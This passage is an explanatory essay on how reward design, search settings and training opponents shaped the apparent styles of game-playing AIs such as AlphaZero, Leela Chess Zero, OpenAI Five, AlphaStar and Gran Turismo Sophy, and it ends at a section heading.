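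Averaging can temporarily make an attack look better than it is. Suppose a sacrifice allows three replies. Two leave the attacker at +0.6, but the third is a good defence that leaves −0.2. Minimax scores the sacrifice at −0.2. If the search has given the replies 30, 30 and 40 per cent of its visits, the average is +0.28. The search also picks the defender's moves by what is best for the defender, so visits shift towards the good defence. When that reply has 90 per cent of the visits, the average is −0.12. AlphaZero searched millions of positions for each move in the match, so the overestimate was probably small for the immediate replies, though it may have been larger in lines far from the position on the board.

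### Two moves with the same score

A sacrifice looks risky both because it gives up material and because it may lose the game. How much the chance of losing matters depends on the values given to a win, a draw and a loss, which for AlphaZero are 1, 0 and −1. Suppose that move A wins 40 per cent of the time, draws 40 per cent and loses 20 per cent, while move B wins 20 per cent, draws 80 per cent and never loses. AlphaZero's reward rates them equally, since A scores 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 and B also scores 0.20, but a cautious person would prefer B.

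Tournaments usually award one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. This is the same scale with different numbers, so the scoring does not explain the person's caution. Caution can still be sensible, for example when a player needs only a draw to win a match.

Small changes in the value of a draw break the tie. If d is that value, A's score minus B's is −0.4d:

| Value of a draw | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
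|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0.28 | 0.36 | B |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Either |
| −0.2 | 0.12 | 0.04 | A |
| −1 (a draw counts as a loss) | −0.20 | −0.60 | A |

An observer who saw only the moves might call the agent in the top row solid and the one in the third row bold. The two agents make identical forecasts and differ only in a number that somebody chose. AlphaZero, in the second row, is neutral about risk and would look fairly bold compared with cautious people.

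Neutrality doesn't explain a preference for attack, though, because an agent that is indifferent between a sharp move and a quiet one has no reason to choose the sharp one more often. The preference may come from how AlphaZero learns its value estimates. If chess is a draw with perfect play, an ideal player would give every sound position a value of 0. AlphaZero's estimates vary more than that because they predict the results of games between copies of itself, which make mistakes. The estimates should be higher in positions where the opposing copy tends to go wrong, and a defender with a cramped king may well do so often. Self-play would then favour steering towards such positions even when a perfect defence exists.

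Silver and colleagues did not test this explanation, but later experiments with Leela Chess Zero, a free program that volunteers built using AlphaZero's published method, show how much a program's style can depend on the mistakes it allows for.

### Contempt

Leela's early networks, like AlphaZero's, predicted a single expected score, which hides the difference between moves A and B. Since July 2019 its networks have predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. Leela's developers illustrate this with two drawn games from a computer championship. In one, Stockfish rated the position exactly level from move 22, but Leela put the chance of a draw below 50 per cent until about move 50. In the other, a dull game, Leela predicted a draw almost from the beginning.

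The separate predictions let users change the value of a draw, as in the table above. A setting for this was added in March 2020, but it had little effect on Leela's choice of openings, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023). Perhaps most sensible opening moves are about equally likely to lead to a draw, so penalizing draws lowers all their scores by about the same amount. Moves A and B differ in their chances of a draw much more than typical opening moves do.

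The contempt setting, introduced in 2023, changes Leela's predictions themselves. The user enters the players' ratings, and Leela adjusts its win, draw and loss chances to allow for the difference. Complicated positions then become more attractive to the stronger side, because a weaker opponent is more likely to make mistakes in them. A related setting controls how much the adjustment affects the choice of moves, and the developers warn that raising it makes Leela gradually more aggressive, until it starts to "overplay". Sadler, who later wrote a guide to the feature, *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, describes Leela as sharpening its play to suit the gap in ratings.

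Contempt works through the search and does not change the network's policy, so the developers recommend searching at least 10,000 positions. The same trained network can therefore play more or less aggressively depending on the user's settings.

The effect is easiest to see in odds games, which Leela starts with one or more pieces missing. Such a position is usually lost against good defence, so Leela needs moves that the opponent will probably answer badly. An ordinary search that runs for too long is less likely to choose these moves, because it finds the good answers and evaluates each move as if the opponent will find them too.

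Joshi's method, search-contempt, limits how well the imagined opponent can defend. On the opponent's turns, the search tries replies in the normal way for a fixed number of visits and then freezes the proportions. It goes on looking for improvements for its own side. Joshi tested both methods in games where Leela started without its queen, always against the same opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
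|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

The ordinary search did worse with 20,000 positions than with 800. Joshi attributes this to the larger search playing more like engines built for normal chess, which are weaker in odds games.

Joshi also had Leela play itself in normal chess, searching 1,000 positions per move, for 100 games at each of several freezing points. When the freezing point was too high ever to take effect, both sides soon exchanged pieces and reached drawn endgames. When the search froze the opponent's replies after about five visits, about half the games had a winner, and long-term sacrifices, trapped pieces and checkmates in the middle of the board became common. Joshi judged the style of the games himself and reports that their quality fell, but the contrast is striking because the method changes only the strength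 of defence assumed in each side's search.

Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a forum discussion from December 2025, explains that the programs that play odds games against people on the website Lichess ran on Leela plus contempt for about a year. Volunteers then trained special networks on games in which Leela, short of a piece, played networks that imitate people. The two never swapped sides, so the new network learned to play like Leela for one side and to expect human play from the other. Training each network took between 100,000 and 500,000 games.

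According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the odds network no longer needed the contempt setting by December 2024, because training had built in a tendency that users had previously switched on by hand. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, calls the resulting style "spectacular" and reports an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Playing without a knight, the program won 14 games, drew two and lost two. A Lichess player's article, *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, says that odds Leela avoids exchanges even when this somewhat weakens its position, and chooses pawn structures that few people know.

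These programs sometimes play cautiously. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman organised a blitz challenge in which Leela started without its queen and its opponents started without a knight. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), he writes that Leela often headed for closed positions where its opponents struggled to make progress. It also generally allowed a draw by repetition if it was still far behind. A draw is a gain for a side that is likely to lose, so the usual scoring favours caution here. Kaufman thinks Leela takes more risks when it starts without two knights but still has its queen.

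AlphaZero had no contempt setting and wasn't trained against imitations of people. It learned to expect an opponent like itself, and kept that expectation when it played Stockfish. So we can't use Leela's odds games to measure how much of AlphaZero's aggression came from anticipating mistakes, but they show that anticipating mistakes can produce sacrifices and complications even when the reward for winning stays the same.

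### Only the result counts

The word "uncompromising" fits AlphaZero's reward, which depended only on the result of the game. A win scored +1 whether it took 30 moves or 130, and neither elegance nor the size of the advantage earned anything. AlphaZero had no reason to relax when it was winning, or to offer a draw to save energy for the next round, as a person might, so its play could seem relentless.

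The same indifference can make a program look slack. Go players win by a margin of points, but AlphaGo's developers scored positions by the probability of winning, so a win by half a point counted as much as a win by twenty. AlphaGo became known for loose-looking moves when it was ahead, which gave up points without endangering the win.

Leela showed something similar in won endgames. In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a computer-chess forum discussion, a user reported that version 0.24.1 outplayed Stockfish 11 in the middlegame but then gave pieces away for nothing and seemed to be "torturing the losing side". The user said it would play properly and win only when it was about to run into the 50-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

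The way Leela scores moves can explain this without cruelty. When almost every move leads to a certain win, all of them score close to +1, so the search has little basis for preferring one over another. Even giving away a spare rook barely changes the score. As the 50-move limit approaches, some moves start to lead to a draw and their scores drop towards 0, so the search again favours moves that make progress.

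In May 2020 Leela Chess Zero's developers added an output that predicts how much longer the game will last. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) explains that they hoped the search would use it to take shorter routes to a win, which would reduce what they called "shuffling". The announcement includes no results because they had not yet trained networks with the new output. But if a preference for short games can remove the apparent torture, there is little reason to attribute the torture to an attitude towards the opponent.

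AlphaZero's published games were unlikely to reveal this kind of dawdling, because in the 2017 match Stockfish resigned once it had rated its position at least nine pawns worse for ten moves in a row. Spectators saw AlphaZero gain winning positions but seldom saw how it played against a hopelessly beaten opponent.

### An aggressive network that never played itself

If AlphaZero's style is the mark of a self-taught player, a network that learned another way shouldn't have it. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that serves as a useful control, although it was built to test how well a network could play without search. The DeepMind team had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position from ten million human games on Lichess, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They trained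 a network with 270 million parameters to reproduce these estimates, and it plays whichever move it predicts Stockfish would rate highest. It did not learn from games of its own or receive any reward for winning.

Ruoss and colleagues asked chess masters to study the network's games. The masters reported an "aggressive enterprising style" with frequent sacrifices for long-term gain. The network pushed its wing pawns in the middlegame and gave up material to expose the enemy king, but tended not to expose its own. Sadler and Regan had found similar themes in AlphaZero's play, and Ruoss and colleagues cite their book in noting the resemblance. One of the analysts enjoyed playing against the network more than against a normal engine.

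This is good evidence that you can't tell a self-taught player by its aggressive style. It would be stronger if the masters had compared unlabelled games by several programs, as Kramnik did with copies of AlphaZero. The published games illustrate the masters' comments, and there is no sign that anyone counted sacrifices in a random sample. Sadler is also one of many people thanked in the paper, so the likeness to AlphaZero may not have been an independent discovery.

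Stockfish 16, the network's teacher, may itself have been influenced by self-play. Ruoss and colleagues write that it used a neural network trained on the evaluations of an earlier, partly hand-written Stockfish. But Stockfish's developers also credit the Leela project with supplying training data for their networks. If this applies to version 16, some of what Leela learned in self-play could have reached the new network through Stockfish. The control case therefore shows that a program can acquire the style without playing itself, though the style may still have originally come from self-play.

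Copying Stockfish's evaluations doesn't fully explain the style, because the masters found it distinct from Stockfish's. Stockfish rated some of the most revealing moves poorly. In one game the network sacrificed a piece to expose the enemy king, which Stockfish evaluated as unsound. The opponent couldn't handle the complications and blundered six moves later. In another game the network's evaluation favored a capture and Stockfish's did not. The masters sided with Stockfish, and by the next move the network's evaluation matched Stockfish's.

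Errors in the network's predictions could produce this optimism. A position might have one quiet move and three sharp ones, where all four really give a 50 per cent chance of winning. Suppose the network rates the quiet move correctly but independently overrates or underrates each sharp move by 10 points, with equal probability. In seven cases out of eight, it will rate at least one sharp move at 60 per cent and play a sharp move. This requires no preference for risk, because picking the highest of several uncertain estimates favours moves that the network has overrated. Ruoss and colleagues did not test for this effect, and it depends on sharp positions being harder to predict, which seems likely.

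A search would catch many such errors. In the team's tournament, AlphaZero's value network was rated 1,992 without search and 2,470 with 400 search simulations. The new network, which never searches, reached 2,895 in blitz games against people on Lichess but only 2,299 against other programs. The two groups of opponents are not directly comparable, and people resign lost games sooner than programs do. But the masters also noted that the aggressive style worked less well against programs that calculate tactics accurately.

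The network was also slow to finish won games. Ruoss and colleagues had given every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100 per cent, whether it took three moves or thirty. The network might begin one winning plan and switch to another on the next move, and it sometimes drew or even lost as a result. When the network's five best moves all looked virtually certain to win, the team let Stockfish choose the move. This fault can arise without self-play, whenever the training target stops distinguishing between winning moves.

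The control case partly supports Kasparov's view that AlphaZero's style showed the truth about chess. Two networks trained very differently both used wing pawns and long-term sacrifices effectively, and one of the new network's sacrifices of a rook for a minor piece was correct. These ideas are probably good chess that older programs undervalued. The agreement would be weaker evidence if Stockfish 16 had learned some of them from Leela.

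But AlphaZero's preferences reflected its training as well as the truth about chess. A perfect player would know whether each position was won, drawn or lost, and would have no use for a value of 0.20. That number is a forecast of the result between players who make mistakes. AlphaZero based its forecasts on games against itself, with a draw scored halfway between a win and a loss. Training against a different opponent or scoring draws differently could change its preferred move in many positions, even though the rules and the result of perfect play would stay the same.

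## Why OpenAI Five and AlphaStar fought the way they did

AlphaZero was rewarded only for the result of the game, but OpenAI Five also earned points for about twenty other things. Berner and colleagues call its "playstyle" "difficult to analyze rigorously" and "likely influenced by our shaped reward function". They did not measure this influence, but they published the full reward function, so we can calculate which habits it would have encouraged.

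### What OpenAI Five earned points for

The entries that matter most for its style of fighting are these:

| Event | Points | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero that gains it |
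| Gaining 100 points of experience, which makes a hero stronger | 0.2 | The hero that gains them |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that makes the kill |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |

Buildings are worth a lot of points, and OpenAI Five earns two thirds of each building's points gradually as the building loses health, so even an unfinished attack on a tower earns something. This fits how OpenAI Five played in August 2018 against a team of former Chinese professionals at The International. The Register (2018) reported that its heroes grouped together to chase enemies and headed straight for the towers within the first two minutes. They led by nine kills to four early on, but lost the game.

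Killing a hero brings gold and experience, which earn points of their own, so the developers gave the kill itself a negative score to reduce the total. If a kill brings 250 gold and 200 experience, for example, the hero that makes it gets 1.5 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.3 points. A kill like this still earns points, though fewer than destroying even the lowest-scoring tower.

OpenAI Five earned points for fighting, but that doesn't fully explain why it fought so much, because the developers also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward. OpenAI (2018) explains in a June post that this keeps the two sides from finding situations in which both gain. If each team kills one hero and collects the same gold, the rewards cancel and neither team gains from the fight. Only the side that comes out ahead earns anything overall, so the reward encourages a team to fight when it is stronger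 and to stay away when it is weaker.

One of OpenAI Five's bolder habits, attacking with badly wounded heroes, went against its reward. People are often cautious with such heroes, but Berner and colleagues thought the program had a very fine sense of when an attack was worth the risk. The reward for a hero's health was x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴ points, where x is the fraction remaining. The program lost 0.56 points when a hero fell from full health to half, and 1.44 when it fell from half to nothing, plus another point for dying. The same damage therefore lost more points when the hero had little health left, which should have favoured the caution that people show.

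Accurate prediction explains these attacks better, and Fogged gave a similar explanation for why the program attacked so readily. Dotabuff, a Dota 2 website that analysed the two games against OG, notes that people can't know exactly how much health they will have left after an enemy's spell or how long an enemy will take to reach them. OpenAI Five received exact health figures several times a second and had played the equivalent of thousands of years of Dota 2.

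### Early rewards and late rewards

Heroes grow much stronger during a game. One that struggles to kill a single weak enemy at the start may later kill many with one stroke, so the late game produces more reward. Without a correction, training would neglect the early game. The developers therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes into the game. The multiplier is 0.6 after ten minutes and 0.36 after twenty.

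Whether this shrinking multiplier could explain why OpenAI Five attacked early depends on how fast the raw points grow. Suppose a hero earns 300 gold a minute at the ten-minute mark and 500 a minute at the twenty-minute mark. With the multiplier, it gets 1.08 points a minute both times. The early game is worth more points a minute than the late game only if the hero's income grows more slowly than that.

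The multiplier does make a success worth more early in the game, for the same raw points. A tower worth 3 points gives each hero 1.8 after ten minutes and 0.65 after thirty. But it also penalizes early recklessness more, since a death subtracts 0.6 points after ten minutes and 0.22 after thirty. Because the multiplier doesn't apply to the reward for winning, winning becomes more important relative to other rewards as the game goes on. After thirty minutes, a barracks is worth 1.3 points to each hero, while the win is still worth 5.

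A clearer reason for the agent's haste was that distant rewards carried very little weight early in training. A reward due in t seconds was weighted by roughly e^(−t/H), where H is a setting called the horizon. The developers raised H from 60 seconds to 840 seconds during training. Points due in five minutes counted for less than 1 per cent of their value at the 60-second horizon and about 70 per cent at the 840-second one. Gold earns points immediately, but the items it buys mostly help in later fights, so an agent with a one-minute horizon has little incentive to build up its strength patiently.

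The longer horizon also improved play. Berner and colleagues continued training an already skilled agent with several different horizons. Its win rate rose with the horizon, up to the longest horizons they tried, which were between six and twelve minutes, although the gains got smaller.

### Team spirit

Some people who watched or played alongside OpenAI Five described it as selfless. The five heroes were copies of one network, but each received its own reward, and a setting called team spirit controlled how much of that reward they shared. If ρ is the hero's own points, ρ̄ is the average for all five heroes and τ is the team spirit, the hero's final reward is

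r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

Suppose that one hero dies, which costs it 1 point, so that a team-mate can gain 3, and nothing happens to the other three. The team average is (3 − 1) / 5 = 0.4, and the heroes receive:

| Team spirit | Hero that dies | Team-mate that gains | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The five rewards add up to 2 in every row, so team spirit affects only each hero's share of the points. Training makes this kind of death less likely when team spirit is 0 and more likely when it is above about 0.71.

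OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1 during training. It started low because sharing makes it harder to tell which hero's actions earned the points. In short tests, agents with no sharing learned fastest at the very beginning, but agents with a team spirit of 0.5 soon did better. Berner and colleagues expected full sharing to be best later in training, since they cared most about the team's success, but these tests stopped too early to show it.

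William "Blitz" Lee, a professional commentator who had played against the June 2018 version of OpenAI Five, told OpenAI that it felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". In April 2019, people played alongside the program in an exhibition game with mixed teams. The broadcaster Jorien "Sheever" van der Heijden said afterwards that her computer-controlled team-mate "gave his life for me" (OpenAI, 2019).

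Fully sharing rewards would produce this kind of behaviour. With a team spirit of 1, a hero's own death lowers its reward by 0.2 points, exactly as much as any team-mate's death does. People usually call a death a sacrifice when someone gave up something that mattered more to them than to others, but by the end of training, a hero's own death no longer affected its reward more than a team-mate's did. We also can't tell from Sheever's account whether the hero died to save her or misjudged a fight.

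OpenAI briefly tried to get both selfish and selfless play from the same network. For each training game, the developers picked the team spirit at random from four values and gave the network that value as an input. They hoped this would lead it to explore different styles, but dropped the idea when it did not seem to help.

### How the style changed during training

OpenAI Five's style changed during the project. Berner and colleagues, drawing on comments from people who played against it, write that the early agent preferred large group fights to gathering resources for later. If it gained an early advantage, it could win in under 20 minutes. If its opponents avoided those fights, it fell far behind and had no way to recover, and its losses often lasted more than 45 minutes.

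OpenAI's June 2018 post describes similar habits in more detail. The heroes moved around the map to ambush opponents who had strayed too far forward, then grouped up to take towers before the other side could organise a defence. The program also gave a lot of early gold and experience to support heroes, which human teams usually leave poor. This brought the team to full strength sooner, so it had more to gain from winning quickly. Human players shared some of its habits. The program repeatedly gave up the part of the map it could hold most easily in exchange for control of the opponents' equivalent, a trade that professionals had also come to favour in the preceding few years. Blitz said he had learned it only after eight years of playing.

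A private match against Team Secret, a professional team, on 9 August 2018 fits the description of the early style well. OpenAI Five won the first game in 17 minutes and lost the next two in 49 and 39 minutes. The other major matches that Berner and colleagues list follow a similar pattern:

| Period | Wins | Average length of a win | Losses | Average length of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2018 | 7 | 22 minutes | 5 | 44 minutes |
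| October 2018 to April 2019 | 12 | 31 minutes | 0 | – |

Two of the later wins, both against Team Lithium in October 2018, took more than 48 minutes. A program that could only win early would probably have lost them. This is rough evidence, because the opponents and the rules changed between matches, the four games from June predate the final training run, and the human teams surrendered in nine of the 19 wins.

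Berner and colleagues report that as OpenAI Five improved, its play became more like that of human teams. It kept up the pressure when it was well ahead, avoided fights and gathered resources when it was behind, and began to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes. Dotabuff, however, remarks on how evenly OpenAI Five spread its gold and experience against OG. The two accounts are compatible, since Berner and colleagues were comparing the program with its earlier play, while Dotabuff was comparing it with human teams. Dotabuff also noticed that the gap between rich and poor heroes widened as the games went on, but never became as large as it does in human teams.

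The shaped reward may have helped keep gold evenly spread across the heroes. When the reward is fully shared, 1,000 gold earns the team the same reward whether one hero collects it all or each hero collects 200. Human teams concentrate gold because some heroes make much better use of it late in the game. OpenAI Five could learn this only from the later fights and wins that the gold contributed to.

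The longer horizon is the most direct explanation for the change from early fighting to greater patience, but Berner and colleagues did not test it. During the same months, the developers increased team spirit and gave the agent more actions to control, and the agent gained far more experience. Its self-play opponents also improved, so early attacks may have stopped working against them.

At one stage, OpenAI Five's heroes tended to stay together on one of the three main paths across the map and fight whoever came near. This earned them more points in the short term, but they missed the resources on the other two paths. To discourage this, the developers began to assign each hero at random to certain paths at the start of a training game. Until a randomly chosen time, a hero lost 0.15 points for every second it spent elsewhere, so it lost about as many points for straying for seven seconds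 as for dying.

It's unclear how much this penalty achieved. Berner and colleagues later trained agents with and without it, found little difference in how quickly they improved, and concluded that it may not have been necessary. Their comparison measured skill, so it doesn't show whether the heroes would have kept moving as a group. The selection of heroes may also have encouraged grouping. A commenter on Dotabuff's article argued that the pool of 17 lacked many of the heroes who are best at holding towers against a massed attack. If so, human teams playing with that pool might have grouped up more as well.

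Berner and colleagues also examined whether the agent planned its attacks on buildings or just did as much damage as it could in the next few seconds. They trained small additional networks to predict, from the agent's internal state, whether each hero would soon help to destroy a particular building. In the first game against OG, the networks correctly predicted several attacks by all five heroes. In another case, the predictions for two heroes rose as they attacked a tower, then fell to zero when human players chased them away. So at least some group attacks could be predicted from the agent's internal state before they were visible on the map, and the agent dropped attacks when conditions changed.

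### A run that counted only wins and losses

Berner and colleagues ran a small experiment in which they rewarded an agent only for the result of the game. They rated it on TrueSkill, a scale on which random play scores 0, their scripted program scores about 100 and the version that beat OG scores 254. The agent reached 155, though it learned much more slowly than one with the shaped reward. The researchers watched some of its games and thought it was less effective at the beginning but had learned to coordinate fights near the end.

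An agent can therefore learn to fight as a team without earning points for kills or towers. The weak openings suggest that OpenAI Five's early activity depended more on the shaped reward. Good openings may take longer to learn from the result alone, because so many actions come between the opening and the end of the game. But the result-only agent also had a horizon of one hour, compared with three minutes for the agent with the shaped reward, so the reward may not be the only cause of the difference. The result-only agent was also far weaker than the OpenAI Five that people know, and its openings might have improved with more training.

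The June 2018 post reports a similar test with an earlier program that played one-on-one Dota 2. Trained only on wins and losses, the program learned about ten times more slowly but still reached the level of semi-professional players.

Even when a reward matches a habit, a program might have learned the habit without it. OpenAI gave its one-against-one program points for blocking the path of its own side's creeps, the small computer-controlled soldiers, because slowing them down is useful. Later, a developer went on holiday and left a two-against-two program training without any such reward, and it had learned to block by the time he got back.

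The shaped reward could also differ from the aim of winning. The experiment with random team spirit had left 128 unused numbers in the network, and a developer accidentally found that setting them to zero made the agent win about 55 per cent of its games against the original, with about the same shaped reward. Training had missed this improvement, probably because it did not earn more points. Some of the habits people noticed may instead have earned points without helping the agent win.

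### Buybacks and other spending

Until December 2018, human-written rules controlled when OpenAI Five bought back a dead hero, so the buybacks its opponents saw that summer were scripted. By the time it played OG, the agent had learned to make these decisions itself. The developers first tried to hand over control all at once, but the agent used buybacks worse than the script had. Because both sides in self-play made the same mistakes, the agent also began to adapt the rest of its strategy to games full of badly timed buybacks. The developers then handed over control gradually, reverting whenever the agent's rating fell.

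In the games against OG, Dotabuff noticed that from about level nine OpenAI Five bought back most of its heroes immediately, even when there was no emergency. Dotabuff said that in a person this would usually be a sign of "tilt", or playing badly out of frustration, but it gave a more practical explanation for the program. The team's wealth was spread so evenly that even its strongest heroes were not expensive to buy back, and a living hero could keep gaining experience and join the next fight.

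According to Player.One, a gaming website, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said the buybacks were not very surprising because the program generally favoured tactics with short-term gains. The shaped reward partly supports this. A hero earns points when it gains gold and does not lose them when it spends the gold. A buyback therefore loses the hero no points, though it might have earned a small bonus by spending the same gold on items. The hero starts earning again immediately and is worse off only later, when it cannot afford an item or another buyback.

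However, the agent's horizon had probably grown to several minutes by then, long enough for many of these later costs to count. OpenAI had also argued in June 2018 that the program gave up quick gold for control of the map, and took this as evidence of long-term planning. "Short-term" may simply mean that OpenAI Five did not save gold for a late emergency, as people do. Its early buybacks could still have been correct. Comparing its win rate with and without them would help settle this, but Berner and colleagues do not report such a test.

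The final agent was also quicker than people to use consumable items and slow-recharging abilities. People tend to save these in case a better moment comes. But a player who holds a two-minute ability for six minutes gives up two or three chances to use it. Giving less weight to later rewards in training would also encourage early use, so this habit could reflect either good play or the way OpenAI trained the agent.

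### Whose style AlphaStar's opponents saw

Vinyals and colleagues rewarded AlphaStar only for the result of the game, apart from the rewards and penalties that kept it close to human play. It got no points for kills or buildings. They did not discount later results, so a win after half an hour counted as much as one after five minutes. We therefore have to look mainly at its opponents to explain its style.

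When the three main agents played frozen copies from the league, they met the most difficult ones most often. If an agent beats an opponent in a fraction x of their games, its chance of meeting that opponent is proportional to (1 − x)^p, where p controls how strongly the league favours difficult opponents. For example, if p is 2 and there are three opponents, which the agent beats 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time, it will play them in about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of these games. An agent trained this way gains little from a trick that works against most opponents but fails badly against a few.

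The other nine agents, which DeepMind called exploiters, had narrower tasks. Three trained only to beat the main agents, and a copy of each joined the league when it could beat all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games or when it ran out of time. The other six looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. The exploiters could specialise in ways that the main agents could not, because their strategies did not have to keep working once opponents had learned to counter them.

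The results of games within the league show this difference. Vinyals and colleagues searched the whole league for rock-paper-scissors cycles and found about three million that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. In a smaller test, adding both kinds of exploiter to the league raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Only main agents played on the public ladder, so human opponents there faced agents that had learned to withstand specialised attacks. This may be why TLO praised the final version's judgement of when to fight and when to pull back.

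The first version of AlphaStar was more aggressive early in training. According to DeepMind's January 2019 post, agents early in the league favoured risky rushes, such as quick attacks with Photon Cannons (armed buildings) or Dark Templars (hard-to-see fighters). Later, they dropped these for other strategies, such as building extra workers to strengthen the economy. OpenAI Five's early group fights similarly became less dominant. In both cases, an all-out attack probably worked best while the opposing agents were still bad at defending.

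DeepMind uses the phrase "internal motivations" for some of the goals it gave individual agents in this league, such as building more of a certain unit. A spectator who saw an agent with that goal keep building the unit might take this for a personal preference, but the developers had put the goal into the agent's training objective.

TLO and MaNa each faced five different networks, so it is hard to say whose style they were describing in January 2019. DeepMind selected the networks from a Nash distribution, which here means the mixture of agents that the rest of the league could exploit least. MaNa's opponents had also trained for a week longer than TLO's. If three rock-paper-scissors players took turns behind a screen, one always playing rock, one paper and one scissors, they would look like a single unpredictable player. Similarly, any one of MaNa's opponents might have been quite predictable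 over five games.

Habits shared by all five networks are better evidence of a common style, and precise control of units in battle may be one. This control depended partly on the rules of the match. DeepMind later clarified that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either professional, although its average rate was lower. The final version had stricter limits, and in tests, allowing more actions unexpectedly made the agents weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents may have spent their training perfecting the details of combat instead of learning a variety of strategies. Limiting an agent's speed can therefore change the style it learns as well as how fast it plays.

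The question is simpler for the final version, because it had one main agent for each race. When Kelazhur said that AlphaStar had a style "entirely its own", he was describing at most three agents, all trained in the same league.

### Gran Turismo Sophy

The developers of Gran Turismo Sophy, a later racing program, adjusted its aggression on purpose and had people judge the results. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the program, which Sony AI built for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. In July 2021 it beat three of the world's top players in time trials by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds a lap. In October, four cars driven by the program raced four leading human players on three tracks. The program took the first two places in every race and scored 104 points to the humans' 52, with double points for the last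 race.

The agent earned points for moving quickly around the track and lost points for leaving it, hitting a wall or losing grip. With only these incentives, it learned to follow a fast car at a safe distance instead of racing it, because it could collect plenty of points without risking a crash. The developers therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing ground to them.

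The developers also had to teach the agent racing etiquette. Motor racing's rules about contact between cars are vague, and human stewards decide who was to blame. The game recorded when two cars touched, but not whose fault it was. The developers first tried to work out the blame automatically and adjust the penalties to fit, but stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. For the final races, the developers penalised the agent for every collision it was involved in, whoever caused it, and added a further penalty if the contact was probably unacceptable. The version that people accepted was therefore trained under a harsher rule than a steward would apply to a human driver.

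Training partners also mattered. A human driver may brake slightly earlier for a corner than the program would, and a program trained only against copies of itself may then hit the car from behind. Wurman and colleagues point out that in racing one driver's mistake can bring a penalty on another, which does not happen in zero-sum games such as chess and Go. They trained the final version against a mixture of earlier agents and the game's slower built-in drivers.

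To measure these effects, they ran seven-lap races with four cars on each side and counted team points and questionable collisions. Agents trained only against the built-in drivers became too aggressive, while those trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive. Removing parts of the collision penalty also made the program noticeably more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards considered all these versions much too unsportsmanlike. Gran Turismo's page about the project quotes Shotaro Ryu, one of the four players the program beat in October, as saying that AI agents "will be great companions for drivers".

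## How far the agents departed from human play, as opponents and as team-mates

Calling a program's play alien means that it is far from human play, and researchers have measured that distance in several ways. One simple method is to take positions from human games and count how often the program would choose the move that the person played. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's direct predecessor.

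### Predicting professionals' moves in Go

The researchers trained two networks of the same design. One learned from self-play for three days, and the other learned by imitation from amateur games. A larger network learned from self-play for 40 days. The team then tested all three on professional games:

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner (lower is better) |
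|---|---|---|
| Imitation of amateur games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

A Go board has 361 points, yet the self-taught networks picked the same move as the professional about half the time. Some of this agreement probably comes from moves any competent player would make, such as rescuing stones under attack.

The imitating network is a useful comparison because it also failed to predict many moves. It predicted 60.4% of the moves in amateur games outside its training data, and its accuracy was six percentage points lower on professional games. The self-taught networks were only another three to five points lower. By this measure, a network trained without human games was not much further from professional play than one trained on the games of thousands of amateurs.

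However, the measure is crude because it counts every disagreement equally, whether the program plays two natural moves in the opposite order or plays something no professional would consider. A few moves in each game could make a style seem very strange while hardly affecting the percentage.

Within its first 24 hours of training, the self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat a player that had learned from human games, although it was worse at predicting human moves. Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that it might be learning a qualitatively different strategy. It might also have been following similar strategies with fewer mistakes, and the prediction percentages are consistent with both explanations.

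The paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of professional games. According to the main text, it was the network trained to imitate human play, but the self-taught networks have lower errors in the table above. If the table is right, the network learned more about who was winning a human game from self-play than from human games.

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered a good deal of human knowledge. During training it found five corner sequences that professionals commonly play, though it later favoured previously unknown variations. After three hours of training it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. But it was slow to learn ladders, long chains of forced captures that people learn almost at the start.

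AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but Mok Jin-seok, the director of South Korea's national Go team, said in 2017 that it seemed to play more like a human than the earlier versions, which had learned from human games. He had watched only a few matches.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

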